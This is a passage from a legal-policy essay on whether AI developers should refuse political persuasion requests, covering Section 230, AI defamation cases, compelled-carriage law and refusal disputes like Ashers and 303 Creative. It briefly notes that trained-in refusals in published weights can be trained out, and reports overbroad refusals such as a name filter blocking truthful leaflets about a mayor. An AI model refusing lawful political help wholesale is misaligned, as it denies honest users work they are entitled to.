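The comparison weakens when the user supplies only an opinion and the model finds the arguments, because the words are no longer entirely the user's own. But that alone does not justify a refusal, since there is nothing wrong with helping people find better arguments for a lawful cause, as debating coaches do. To justify refusing, the developer still needs to identify something wrong with what the model would contribute.

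Word processors also have a mail-merge function, which can put a different name on each of 5,000 letters. Nobody thinks the software should block political campaigns from using it. In request 3 the model also changes the argument in each letter. Mail merge can already produce the same number of letters, so any objection to request 3 has to be about the different arguments.

How much a refusal prevents depends on how much the model would contribute to the fake comments. If a user has already typed all 200 and wants the spelling corrected, a refusal prevents little, because the deception is nearly finished. If he wants the model to invent the residents, a refusal denies him work that would take him days to do convincingly.

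### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them and host the model, so every request passes through their systems. The legal comparison with toolmakers fits published weights much better than hosted models. In *Sony* the Court noted that the company's only contact with Betamax users came "at the moment of sale", and a developer's contact with people who download its weights may end at release. Under *Grokster*, offering updates or technical support would not by itself make the developer liable.

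The developer of a hosted model stays involved while customers use it. The *Sony* opinion mentions earlier cases in which courts held dance halls liable when the bands they hired played music without permission, but spared landlords who leased premises to an infringer for a fixed rent. The developer has control like the dance hall's, because it can filter a request, retrain the model or close the account. If it charges a flat subscription, its income looks more like the landlord's. In the *Cox* litigation, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the appeals court found that Cox did not profit directly from piracy, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online.

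Another weakness of refusals trained into published weights is that people with technical skill can often train them out. An influence operation with a competent engineer could do this, but a resident using a leaflet-writing app probably could not, so broad political refusals would mainly restrict honest users. It is still worth training models to refuse to invent residents for a user who has admitted the deception. This would affect almost no honest users, and it may stop deceivers who won't make the effort to remove the refusal.

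Strict rules for hosted models could also push users towards models with published weights. Seltzer (2006) recalls in *Internet Law 2006* that after a court ordered Napster to stop running its central directory, programmers quickly built file-sharing programs that did not need one. If hosted models refuse to write fake comments, some fakers will likewise move to models that nobody monitors. Developers of hosted models should accept that outcome, because otherwise their own models would be writing the comments.

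The case for refusing to write texts that a campaign signs is weaker. If refused, the campaign might switch to a model it can download and run itself, and the developer hosting the original model could then no longer notice if the texts became dishonest.

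## Publishers and authors, and whose words a model's output is

In every toolmaker case, a customer committed the wrong, but a model can introduce a wrong that its user never intended. Suppose a resident asks for a leaflet against the mayor, and the model writes, falsely, that she gave a paving contract to her brother. The resident had never thought of the accusation, and his neighbours can't tell where it came from. The mayor may be able to sue more than one party for defamation.

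### Publishers, repeaters and distributors

To defame someone, a person must communicate a false and damaging statement about them to somebody else. Lawyers call this publication even when the audience is tiny, so a chatbot's answer to a single user may qualify. US law generally also requires fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a politician or other public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a plaintiff who sues an organisation must prove actual malice by the people there who were responsible for the publication. That is hard when nobody at the company wrote or saw the statement.

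Anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. If a newspaper reports a neighbour's claim that the mayor takes bribes, it has to defend the accusation itself, and proving that the neighbour made it isn't enough. So a developer gains little if its model adds "according to local reports" to an invented claim. The resident who hands out the leaflet also publishes the accusation, although his honest belief in it may mean he was not at fault.

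In defamation law, one person's liability doesn't cancel another's, so an author and a newspaper can both be liable for the same sentence. Under the tool-neutrality view, by contrast, the user's responsibility is a reason to excuse the developer.

Distributors are the main exception, but a bookseller can become liable once a complaint alerts him to a libel. Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023) proposes a similar rule for AI, under which a developer that learns its model is producing a particular false accusation would have to block it or risk liability. The rule suits a model's mistakes fairly well, since a company can often stop one it knows about. The comparison with booksellers is still generous to developers, because their models write the accusations rather than just distributing them.

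### How moderation became a legal risk

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York applied the distributor's standard to an online service. CompuServe gave its subscribers access to a gossip newsletter, which an outside firm uploaded without review by CompuServe. After the newsletter published statements about a competitor, the competitor sued CompuServe. The judge compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand and dismissed the claim because CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

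Prodigy, a rival service, lost in 1995 because it had done more to control what users posted. It advertised itself as suitable for families, published content guidelines and used software to screen messages for offensive words. An anonymous user on its financial message board accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud, and the brokerage's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York trial judge held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, even though users posted about 60,000 messages a day.

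After these two decisions, the safest course for an online service was to stop moderating. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had avoided creating the same incentive for contract printers in 1980. Under the *Stratton Oakmont* rule, a model's refusal to write some leaflets might make its developer liable for every leaflet the model did write.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One provision bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. A second protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* links the first provision to free expression and the second to voluntary filtering.

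In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protects a service even after someone has complained about a post. Other courts followed, which largely abolished the distributor's knowledge standard for online services in the United States. If Section 230 covers an AI model's answer, the developer can ignore complaints about it, but otherwise the developer may face a publisher's liability.

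### Applying Section 230 to a prompt and its output

A service's protection under Section 230 depends on who provided the words. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One sentence can therefore have two providers, and a service loses its protection if it is one of them.

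The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website for people looking for housing. The site required users to answer questions on subjects such as their sex and whether they had children, and the Ninth Circuit held it partly responsible for the allegedly discriminatory profiles that resulted. But as *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) recounts, the site kept its immunity for an open comment box because it neither told users what to write there nor encouraged anything illegal. The court asked whether a site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. An editor would meet that test by deleting "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, but not by correcting a user's spelling.

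Applied to a model, the test has four steps:

1. Pick out the statement that the plaintiff objects to. A leaflet may contain some sentences that Section 230 covers and others that it doesn't.
2. Check whether the user supplied that statement in the prompt.
3. If the model added or altered it, decide whether the change contributed to what makes it unlawful.
4. If it did, the developer loses its immunity, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, including fault.

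The false claim about the mayor's brother can enter a leaflet in several ways.

| What the user asks for | What the model adds | Probable result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrections to a leaflet that already makes the claim | Nothing of substance | Immune |
| A livelier version of a leaflet that already makes the claim | New wording, and an invented detail that the brother's bid was the highest | Arguably immune for the user's claim, but not for the detail |
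| A leaflet against the mayor, with no facts supplied | The whole claim | Not immune |
| An invented scandal about the mayor | The whole claim, to order | Not immune, though the user is responsible too |

A recent case makes the second row less certain. Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool generates new text and pictures from an advertiser's message. Investors who lost money in a penny-stock fraud alleged that the scammers had used the tool for their Facebook and Instagram advertisements. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss their case, *Bouck v. Meta*, under Section 230. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the text without the scammers' ideas, "but that language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Eric Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). If other judges agree, a developer might be liable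 for a user's own accusation once its model has reworded it.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call this conclusion unprecedented. They argue that Seeborg could have denied immunity because Meta had contributed to the advertisements, without treating them as Meta's own creation. That would have been better, because it would have recognized the scammers' role in creating the text. Seeborg dismissed the case in June on a different ground, that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims.

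On the same day as his March ruling, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, in which the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread similar advertisements. The contrast weakens the argument in Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that Section 230 extends to generative AI. The law firm relies on cases about algorithms that recommend other people's posts, whereas a generative model writes the post itself. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, as saying that the statute "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the challenged content.

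Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's argument that only software had reviewed the advertisements. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim not to know what was happening. Goldman objects that this skips the difficult question of when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. The objection is fair, because Seeborg's approach would treat a company whose filter missed a libel much like one whose employee read the libel and did nothing.

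### What courts have decided about false outputs

The first major US decision went to the developer. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three independent grounds:

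- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up.
- Walters had not proved negligence, let alone the actual malice that a public figure must show.
- He had suffered no harm that entitled him to damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a model known to invent things. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. The judge instead wanted evidence of what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done.

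The first ground offers little protection for political leaflets. Riehl saw OpenAI's warnings on his screen and worked out within 90 minutes that the answer was false. A voter who receives a leaflet sees no such warning and may not know that a model wrote it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a better case than Walters had. It says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and cited web pages that did not support the claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company does not seem to be a public figure, so it would not have to prove actual malice. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed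 the deadline for moving it to federal court.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google. He sued Meta after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, hired him to advise it on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot. The settlement may have been sensible, but it shows that a libel claim about a few sentences can give the claimant a say in how a model handles politics generally.

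Starbuck's suit against Google lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a fictitious criminal record. Google responded that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" the statements (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). This defence applies the tool-neutrality view, and it would be a good one if Starbuck had been the only reader. But he says two people approached him about things they had read in output from Google's AI. He also says that, according to the AI's own output, 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him.

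In July 2026 Adams, a Delaware judge, refused to dismiss the case. Google had objected that Starbuck relied on its AI's confession while calling the AI an habitual liar. Adams answered that at this stage Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible. She took the same approach to the AI's supposed admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Chatbots' accounts of their own design are unreliable, and this allegation may well fail once Google produces evidence. Starbuck's complaints to Google's legal department look more substantial. He sent two before any of the 22 outputs appeared, and if they identified the same falsehoods, Google had the kind of notice that makes a bookseller liable. Adams did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for its motion that it can.

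German courts have gone further. In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that it said relied heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning group that denies receiving any public money. In September the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim. LG Hamburg (2025) reasoned that users would give Grok's answers extra weight because Grok described them as based on facts, and that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account, even though software had written them. The order was a preliminary injunction, and Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* lists its finality as unknown.

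In May 2026 a Munich court reached a similar result against Google, after AI Overviews had linked two publishing companies to fraud. Google argued that it was only aggregating other people's information, but some of the claims did not appear on any page the overview cited. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the court's concern that the companies could not sue the people who wrote those pages for something they had never written, so nobody would be responsible if Google was not. This ruling is also preliminary, and Connor, writing for the broadcaster DW, reported that Google would appeal.

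The countries differ less than these cases suggest, because the claims were different. Campact and the publishers asked for injunctions, which a German court can grant without finding that anyone was careless. Walters sued for defamation under rules that required him to prove fault. A developer might reasonably owe a correction for any false statement its model makes about someone, but owe damages only if the developer was careless or ignored a complaint.

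### Whose speech it is

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a television character. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the words were speech "at this stage", and she let most of the case proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so the court will not decide the question in this case.

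The words may be the developer's. Jess Miers, a law professor quoted in Reason, says that chatbots "aren't autonomous actors" and that they express their developers' editorial framing. She accepts that this makes developers at least partly creators of the output, which puts them outside Section 230. Her view works better for false claims that a model makes up than for opinions in the speeches it writes, because one model may write for two rival candidates within a minute.

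A model's output may also be the user's speech. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that people use AI to create speech of their own, so restricting the model restricts its users. This was one of several reasons they gave for protecting AI output, along with the interests of developers and readers. The argument is clearly right about the tenant who has a model correct her leaflet.

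The US Copyright Office has considered how far this argument extends, though only for copyright. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that with current technology, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. It reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas, that the system determines how to express them, and that the same prompt can produce a different result each time. The Office accepted that people own the copyright in their own writing if it remains recognisable in the output, and that they can gain copyright by creatively arranging or changing what the model produces.

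This is awkward for the claim that a model is just another instrument, because nobody loses the copyright in a novel by typing it on a word processor. On the Office's reasoning, the tenant is still the author of her corrected leaflet, while someone who asks for "a speech against the rent cap" is not the author of the speech. But authorship doesn't settle responsibility. Voters rightly hold a candidate to a speech she delivers even if a speechwriter wrote it, because she has adopted the words, much as xAI adopted Grok's. Someone who orders a speech from a model, reads it and delivers it has done the same, so the tool-neutrality view can still be right about who answers for the opinions, even if that person isn't the author.

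Others think the speaker hardly matters. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, argued in 2023 that an AI system has no free speech rights, but that restricting its output can violate the rights of the people who would read it. Barthold builds on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a postcard to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' rights, not those of the Chinese publisher. Character Technologies made a similar argument and, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers.

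Goldman observes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this theory has a tactical advantage for developers. A company that relies on its users' right to receive words need not say who published them, and can still deny being the publisher when someone sues for defamation. Readers' interest is still real, and it helps to sort political requests. A signed leaflet gives a voter an argument to accept or reject, while 200 comments from invented residents give a councillor false information about who holds the view. The constitutional right binds only governments, so users have no claim under it against a developer that refuses, but a developer can still take readers into account.

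The opposing view is that a model's output isn't speech. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the *Garcia* court that models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It added that copyright law already denies protection to works that no human created. Garcia's lawyers cited a 1980s case about a talking cat, in which the judges remarked that the cat was not a person with a right to free speech.

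The example of the cat is irrelevant because nobody in *Garcia* claimed rights for the chatbot. The copyright argument also fails, because newspapers have a constitutional right to print a bare list of facts even though it has no copyright. If a model's words were not speech, the First Amendment might not prevent a legislature from forbidding models to criticise the governor. Verfassungsblog (2025) defends the more moderate position that the First Amendment may protect some algorithmic output without protecting everything an AI generates.

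Conway also treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app says. The distinction is certainly unclear in some cases, but it still helps separate some complaints about political persuasion. For example, if a campaign chatbot hides the fact that it is a machine, that is a design fault whether it argues for or against the rent cap, but a weak argument about rents is not.

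### Editorial freedom without responsibility

Critics of technology companies often say that a company claiming a newspaper's freedom to choose what it publishes should also accept a newspaper's liability. A US court once likened Google's removal of websites from search results to an editor's decision, while in Munich Google described its AI summaries as other people's information. The two descriptions are in tension, although they concerned different products under different laws.

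In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit accepted a version of the criticism. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died attempting it. The court noted that the Supreme Court had recently described a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression, in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The judges reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, they were not information from someone else, so Section 230 did not cover them.

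The objection to *Anderson* is that Congress wrote Section 230 so that services like Prodigy, which had exercised editorial control, could keep doing so without a publisher's liability. A company can claim both protections without contradiction, because the First Amendment question is whether the government is interfering with the company's expression, and the Section 230 question is who supplied the harmful information. The editor of an anthology, for example, expresses a view by choosing the poems but didn't write them.

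That objection is persuasive for feeds but much weaker for models. TikTok chose among videos its users had made, but nobody gave Google the accusations about Starbuck. A developer can take both positions only for the part of a text the user supplied. It may decline to polish one leaflet without becoming liable for every leaflet it does polish. When the model composes the accusation, the bargain in Section 230 doesn't apply, because the victim has no other speaker to sue.

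Newspapers have both editorial freedom and limited responsibility for what they print. The actual-malice rule protects a paper that makes an honest mistake about a politician, and it would protect a developer too. So a developer that claims a publisher's freedom would have to take reasonable care over statements about private people and correct what it learns is false, but it would not have to guarantee that every sentence is true.

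### Why defamation explains few political refusals

Even a developer fully liable as a publisher would have little legal reason to refuse most political persuasion requests. Defamation concerns false statements of fact about identifiable people or organisations. "The mayor doesn't care about tenants" is an opinion, and "her budget will bankrupt the city" is a prediction. A policy such as a rent cap can't be defamed, and neither American nor English law lets a city council sue for libel. Campaigns mostly want models to write opinions, predictions, and criticism of policies or public bodies.

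The test requests show that defamation law is a poor match for the reasons for concern. The candidate's speech is safe unless it includes a false accusation. The letter to the neighbour is also safe if its claims about the mayor are true, however cruelly it plays on the neighbour's insecurities. The 200 comments from invented residents are the clearest case for refusal among the written requests, but they may contain nothing false about any real person, and libel law would then give the developer no reason to refuse them.

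Liability matters somewhat for the 5,000 campaign texts, because the model could invent something in any of them. If one text in a thousand falsely accused the opposing candidate, about five voters would receive a false accusation, and the campaign might never notice. This is a reason to check the texts for factual claims about people, or to have the model take such claims from a list the campaign has approved, but not a reason to refuse to write to voters.

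Fear of libel can still produce bad refusals. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, which he had in fact helped to expose. By late 2024 ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it reached his name, apparently because of a filter. Such a filter prevents the libel, but it would also block a leaflet that praised him or truthfully criticised his record.

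A model can do part of a job, whereas a printer could only take it or turn it away. If the resident asks for a leaflet about the paving contract, the model can write the argument for open bidding and ask him what evidence he has about the brother. If he produces council minutes that record the award and the family connection, the accusation belongs in the leaflet.

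## Whether the law can forbid or require refusals

Libel law gives a developer little reason to refuse a political leaflet, but it doesn't oblige the developer to write one either. A legislature might want to require models to write for every campaign or to refuse some requests, but in the United States the First Amendment restricts both kinds of law. A campaign has no constitutional claim against OpenAI for turning it away, though OpenAI may have grounds to challenge a state's order to serve that campaign.

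Compelled carriage is a legal duty to transmit or host speech that a business would rather turn away. Telegraph and telephone companies have long had this duty. The US Supreme Court has been much warier of imposing it on businesses that choose what to present.

### A newspaper, a radio station, a cable company and a law school

In 1972, Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' association in Dade County, ran for the Florida House of Representatives. The *Miami Herald* attacked him in two editorials, one of which called him "Czar Tornillo" and accused him of leading an illegal strike. He demanded that the paper print his replies. A 1913 Florida statute gave a candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply, as prominent as the attack and no longer than it, and made it a crime for the newspaper to refuse. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the statute in *Miami Herald Publishing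 Co. v. Tornillo* (1974).

In Miami Herald v. Tornillo, the Supreme Court reasoned that a law requiring newspapers to print candidates' replies cost them money and took up space they could use for something else. It added that the law would have failed even without those burdens, because it interfered with editors' choice of what to print. The first reason hardly applies to a model, which can write one candidate's speech without leaving anything else out. The second applies only if a developer deciding what its model will write resembles an editor deciding what goes in the paper.

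Tornillo's side argued that the press was no longer competitive, and cited a report that effective competition remained in only 4% of large American cities. The Court had some sympathy with this complaint but did not accept that it justified telling an editor what to publish. Market power may still be the best policy argument for making developers serve everyone.

A year earlier, in *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the Court had held that neither the Constitution nor the Communications Act required broadcasters to sell time for advertisements on controversial issues. WTOP, a Washington radio station, had refused to sell a group of businessmen time for one-minute advertisements against the Vietnam War, because it sold no such time for controversial issues. The Democratic National Committee, which expected similar trouble, asked regulators to rule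 that stations could not have such a policy. An appeals court thought it unconstitutional to accept commercial advertisements while banning political ones, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

The Court worried that a right to buy airtime would mostly benefit people who could pay, and that regulators would have to decide case by case who should be heard. The worry about money is weaker for AI models, because a speech costs the user almost nothing. The worry about regulators is at least as strong, because an agency that enforced a duty to write for every campaign would have to decide whether a dull speech was a disguised refusal.

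Congress can still impose some duties on broadcasters. It has required stations to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1981. But unlike AI developers, stations hold licences to use scarce public frequencies.

The government won two later cases. Federal rules required cable companies to set aside channels for local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court accepted that choosing channels is an editorial activity, but in 1997 it upheld the rules because they preserved local television for households without cable. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools wanted to exclude military recruiters because the armed forces barred openly gay people. The Court upheld a statute requiring the schools to admit the recruiters because a school isn't speaking when it hosts job interviews.

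The results depended largely on whether the duty changed the business's own expression and whether the government was trying to change the balance of opinion. A law requiring developers to sell access to rival software firms on equal terms would be something like the cable rules, while one requiring a model to write speeches its developer wanted it to refuse would be more like Florida's right of reply.

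### What *Moody* decided and left open

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to counter what their politicians saw as bias against conservatives on social media. The Texas law barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which had not worked out everything the laws covered. A rule that is unconstitutional for Facebook's News Feed might be acceptable for its private messages.

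Justice Kagan, writing for a majority, nevertheless explained why Texas's law would probably fail as applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. A company that selects, ranks and labels posts under its own standards engages in expression. It keeps its constitutional protection even if it lets most posts through and nobody mistakes them for its own views. Texas also could not justify the law by wanting a better balance of opinion, because the First Amendment forbids a state from adjusting private speech for that purpose.

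This reasoning would help a developer that refuses only a few political requests. It would also help one whose model allegedly leans left, since a state could not require the developer's model to write more conservative speeches just for political balance.

The comparison with a feed is imperfect, though. Kagan relied on the Boston parade case, in which each marching group affected the message of the whole. A model's answers to different users never appear together, so writing a speech for the mayor's challenger doesn't change anyone else's answer. A stronger argument for a developer is that composing a speech is at least as expressive as arranging other people's posts.

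Kagan left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed whose algorithm simply gives users what their past behaviour suggests they want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, thought the Constitution protected a decision by people at a company to remove posts that support a candidate, even if an algorithm they built for the purpose did most of the deleting. She asked, but did not answer, whether any human being makes an expressive choice when the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", tell it to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide what is hateful.

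Her doubts matter because only five justices, including her, joined the majority opinion in full (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* suggests that hers could be the deciding vote in a future case.

Barrett was discussing AI that sorts other people's posts, but her distinction also applies to refusals. OpenAI's staff wrote a rule against manipulating particular demographic groups and train models to follow it, so a model that refuses such a request is carrying out a human decision. It is much harder to say who decided that a model should refuse to write a flyer against one leader but write the same flyer against another, as the Oversight Board found. A developer might reply that it chose the training and could have corrected the result. Still, refusals that follow the developer's written rules probably have the best claim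 to protection.

The gap Kagan left is also a problem for developers who hold the tool-neutrality view. The more a developer insists that its model only gives users what they ask for, the less the model's occasional refusals look like editorial judgment. JOLT Digest describes two lawsuits, one against Meta and one against TikTok, in which judges cited the gap against the companies when they relied on *Moody*. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, expects lower courts to spend years on such questions.

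Barrett also noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. If executives in China decide what a model refuses, the developer may be unable to challenge an American law that overrides their decisions on constitutional grounds. American users could still claim their own right to receive what the model writes.

### The argument for some duty to carry

Volokh made the case for a limited duty three years before *Moody*. He distinguishes hosting a post for people who seek it out from recommending it to people who did not ask. Relying on *Turner* and *Rumsfeld*, among other cases, he thinks a legislature could probably forbid viewpoint discrimination in hosting, meaning different treatment of speech because of the opinion it expresses. Recommendations, in his view, are the company's own speech, so a legislature could not dictate them. He worries that companies will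 turn economic power into political power, especially in a close election, when even slight interference with one side's ability to reach voters could change the result.

A model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it answers only people who ask, as a host does, but usually composes the answer itself. Volokh's argument therefore works best for translations and spelling checks, where the user supplies the text.

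Adam Candeub, another law professor, would go further. In *From Prof. Adam Candeub on the Texas Social Media Law*, he argues that when a legislature calls businesses common carriers, it has judged that they should "stay in their lane" and not interfere with their customers' expression. He says the Texas law would not have filled social media with rubbish, because it let companies remove whole categories of content. Facebook could ban nudity, for example, but not people who argue for naturism. Texas's lawyer similarly told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove every post about al-Qaeda but could not remove only the favourable ones.

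A law of this kind, though meant to protect users' speech, could lead models to refuse more political requests. It would apparently let a developer ban all campaign material, as Anthropic did in 2024, but would not let the developer allow material for most parties and refuse it for one it considered racist. A cautious developer might then have its model refuse political requests altogether, and users would lose a good deal of lawful help.

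Bhagwat (2025), in *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, replies that advocates of the Texas law have the definition backwards, because a carrier is indifferent to what it carries and their complaint is that social media companies are not. He adds that a legislature can't remove a company's constitutional rights by relabelling it. Massachusetts had classified the Boston parade as a public accommodation (a business or service open to everyone), but the organisers still won. Bhagwat accepts that email and direct messages may be close enough to traditional carriage for a state to regulate them.

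He is right about the label, but the point about indifference is less convincing. A new legal duty is meant to change how companies behave, so their current behaviour is not an argument against it. Bhagwat's more useful suggestion is that the right to exclude speech may deserve weaker protection than the right to include it, as long as the company can make clear that the government required the material. That seems sensible for models. A state that forbade them to criticise its governor would distort debate more than one that required them to write for the governor's opponents and let the developer add a disclaimer.

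### Refusing a customer and refusing a message

Discrimination law can also force a business to serve someone, but the UK Supreme Court has distinguished refusing a customer from refusing a message. In 2014 Gareth Lee ordered a cake from Ashers, a Belfast bakery with Christian owners, and asked for the slogan "Support Gay Marriage" in icing. The bakery took the order, then cancelled it and refunded him. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the court sided with the bakery. Lady Hale reasoned that the owners objected to the message rather than to Lee. They would have refused the slogan to a heterosexual customer too, and they would have sold Lee a different cake.

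Northern Ireland also forbids businesses to discriminate because of a customer's political opinion. Hale accepted that this issue was harder, since a slogan may be almost inseparable from the opinion of the person who orders it. But she held that the law should not force the owners to express a view they rejected. She added that they could also have refused a slogan supporting a political party.

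An Ontario court had struck a different balance in *Brockie* (2002). Scott Brockie, a Toronto printer, refused on religious grounds to print letterhead, envelopes and business cards for the Canadian Lesbian and Gay Archives. The court upheld an order requiring him to serve gay and lesbian customers and their organisations, but added that he need not print anything in direct conflict with the core of his religious beliefs. He therefore had to print the stationery, but might have been free to refuse a pamphlet.

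In Kentucky, a T-shirt company called Hands On Originals refused to print shirts for a gay pride festival. An appeals court accepted in 2017 that the company had objected to the message. The Kentucky Supreme Court ended the case in 2019 without settling the free speech question, on the ground that the local ordinance protected individuals and the customer was an organisation. That ground could matter in political disputes, where a customer who is refused will often be a party or a campaign.

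The US Supreme Court did reach the free speech question in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. The Court held that the state could not force her to create designs expressing a message she disagreed with. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that Colorado's reasoning would let governments make speechwriters write what they do not believe.

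That is the closest any of these cases comes to a model being asked for a campaign speech. Inserra (2026), in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, argues that decisions about what an AI tool will generate are expressive in the same way. But Colorado had conceded that Smith's websites were expressive, and she planned to design each one herself. Nobody at OpenAI writes the speeches that ChatGPT produces. A court could protect a human speechwriter without deciding whether the same protection covers a developer that has never seen the speech.

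Suppose a developer's model writes speeches for one party's candidates but refuses to write them for the other's. Two tests can help show whether it is refusing the message or the customer. It is refusing the message if it also turns down a politics professor who asks for a sample speech for the disfavoured party. If it also refuses to organise that party's volunteer rota, it is refusing the customer. Under *303 Creative*, the developer has a fairly good argument for refusing the message but a poor one for refusing the customer, because organising a rota would require it to express very little.

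Refusing to correct spelling or translate falls between the two, because the message is the customer's own. The letterhead that Brockie refused to print is probably the best comparison. The developer's argument weakens further if the model corrects the other party's leaflets.

Even refusing a customer because of their political beliefs is lawful unless a statute protects those beliefs, and many anti-discrimination statutes do not. The main US federal law on public accommodations does not cover ideology. According to Volokh, some American jurisdictions protect party affiliation and others protect political beliefs more broadly. Washington, DC, protects political affiliation, and Seattle protects political ideology. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs, which can include some political philosophies but not mere support for a party. Quebec and Manitoba protect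 political belief when people seek services, while Ontario's human rights code does not list it.

Where such a law exists, a developer outside the United States may find it harder than the bakers did to rely on conscience. Hale protected the bakers' company because a ruling against it would in effect have penalised the family that owned it, and Brockie had religious beliefs of his own. A developer that has thousands of shareholders and says its model will write for any party can hardly claim that one party's speech offends its conscience. It would need another reason for refusing, such as deception, and would have to apply that reason to every party.

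### Officials who want different answers

A government can also try to influence refusals without passing a law about them. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan, a Republican, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote in July to four of those companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta) because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Donald Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that this was a deceptive business practice and demanded internal documents.

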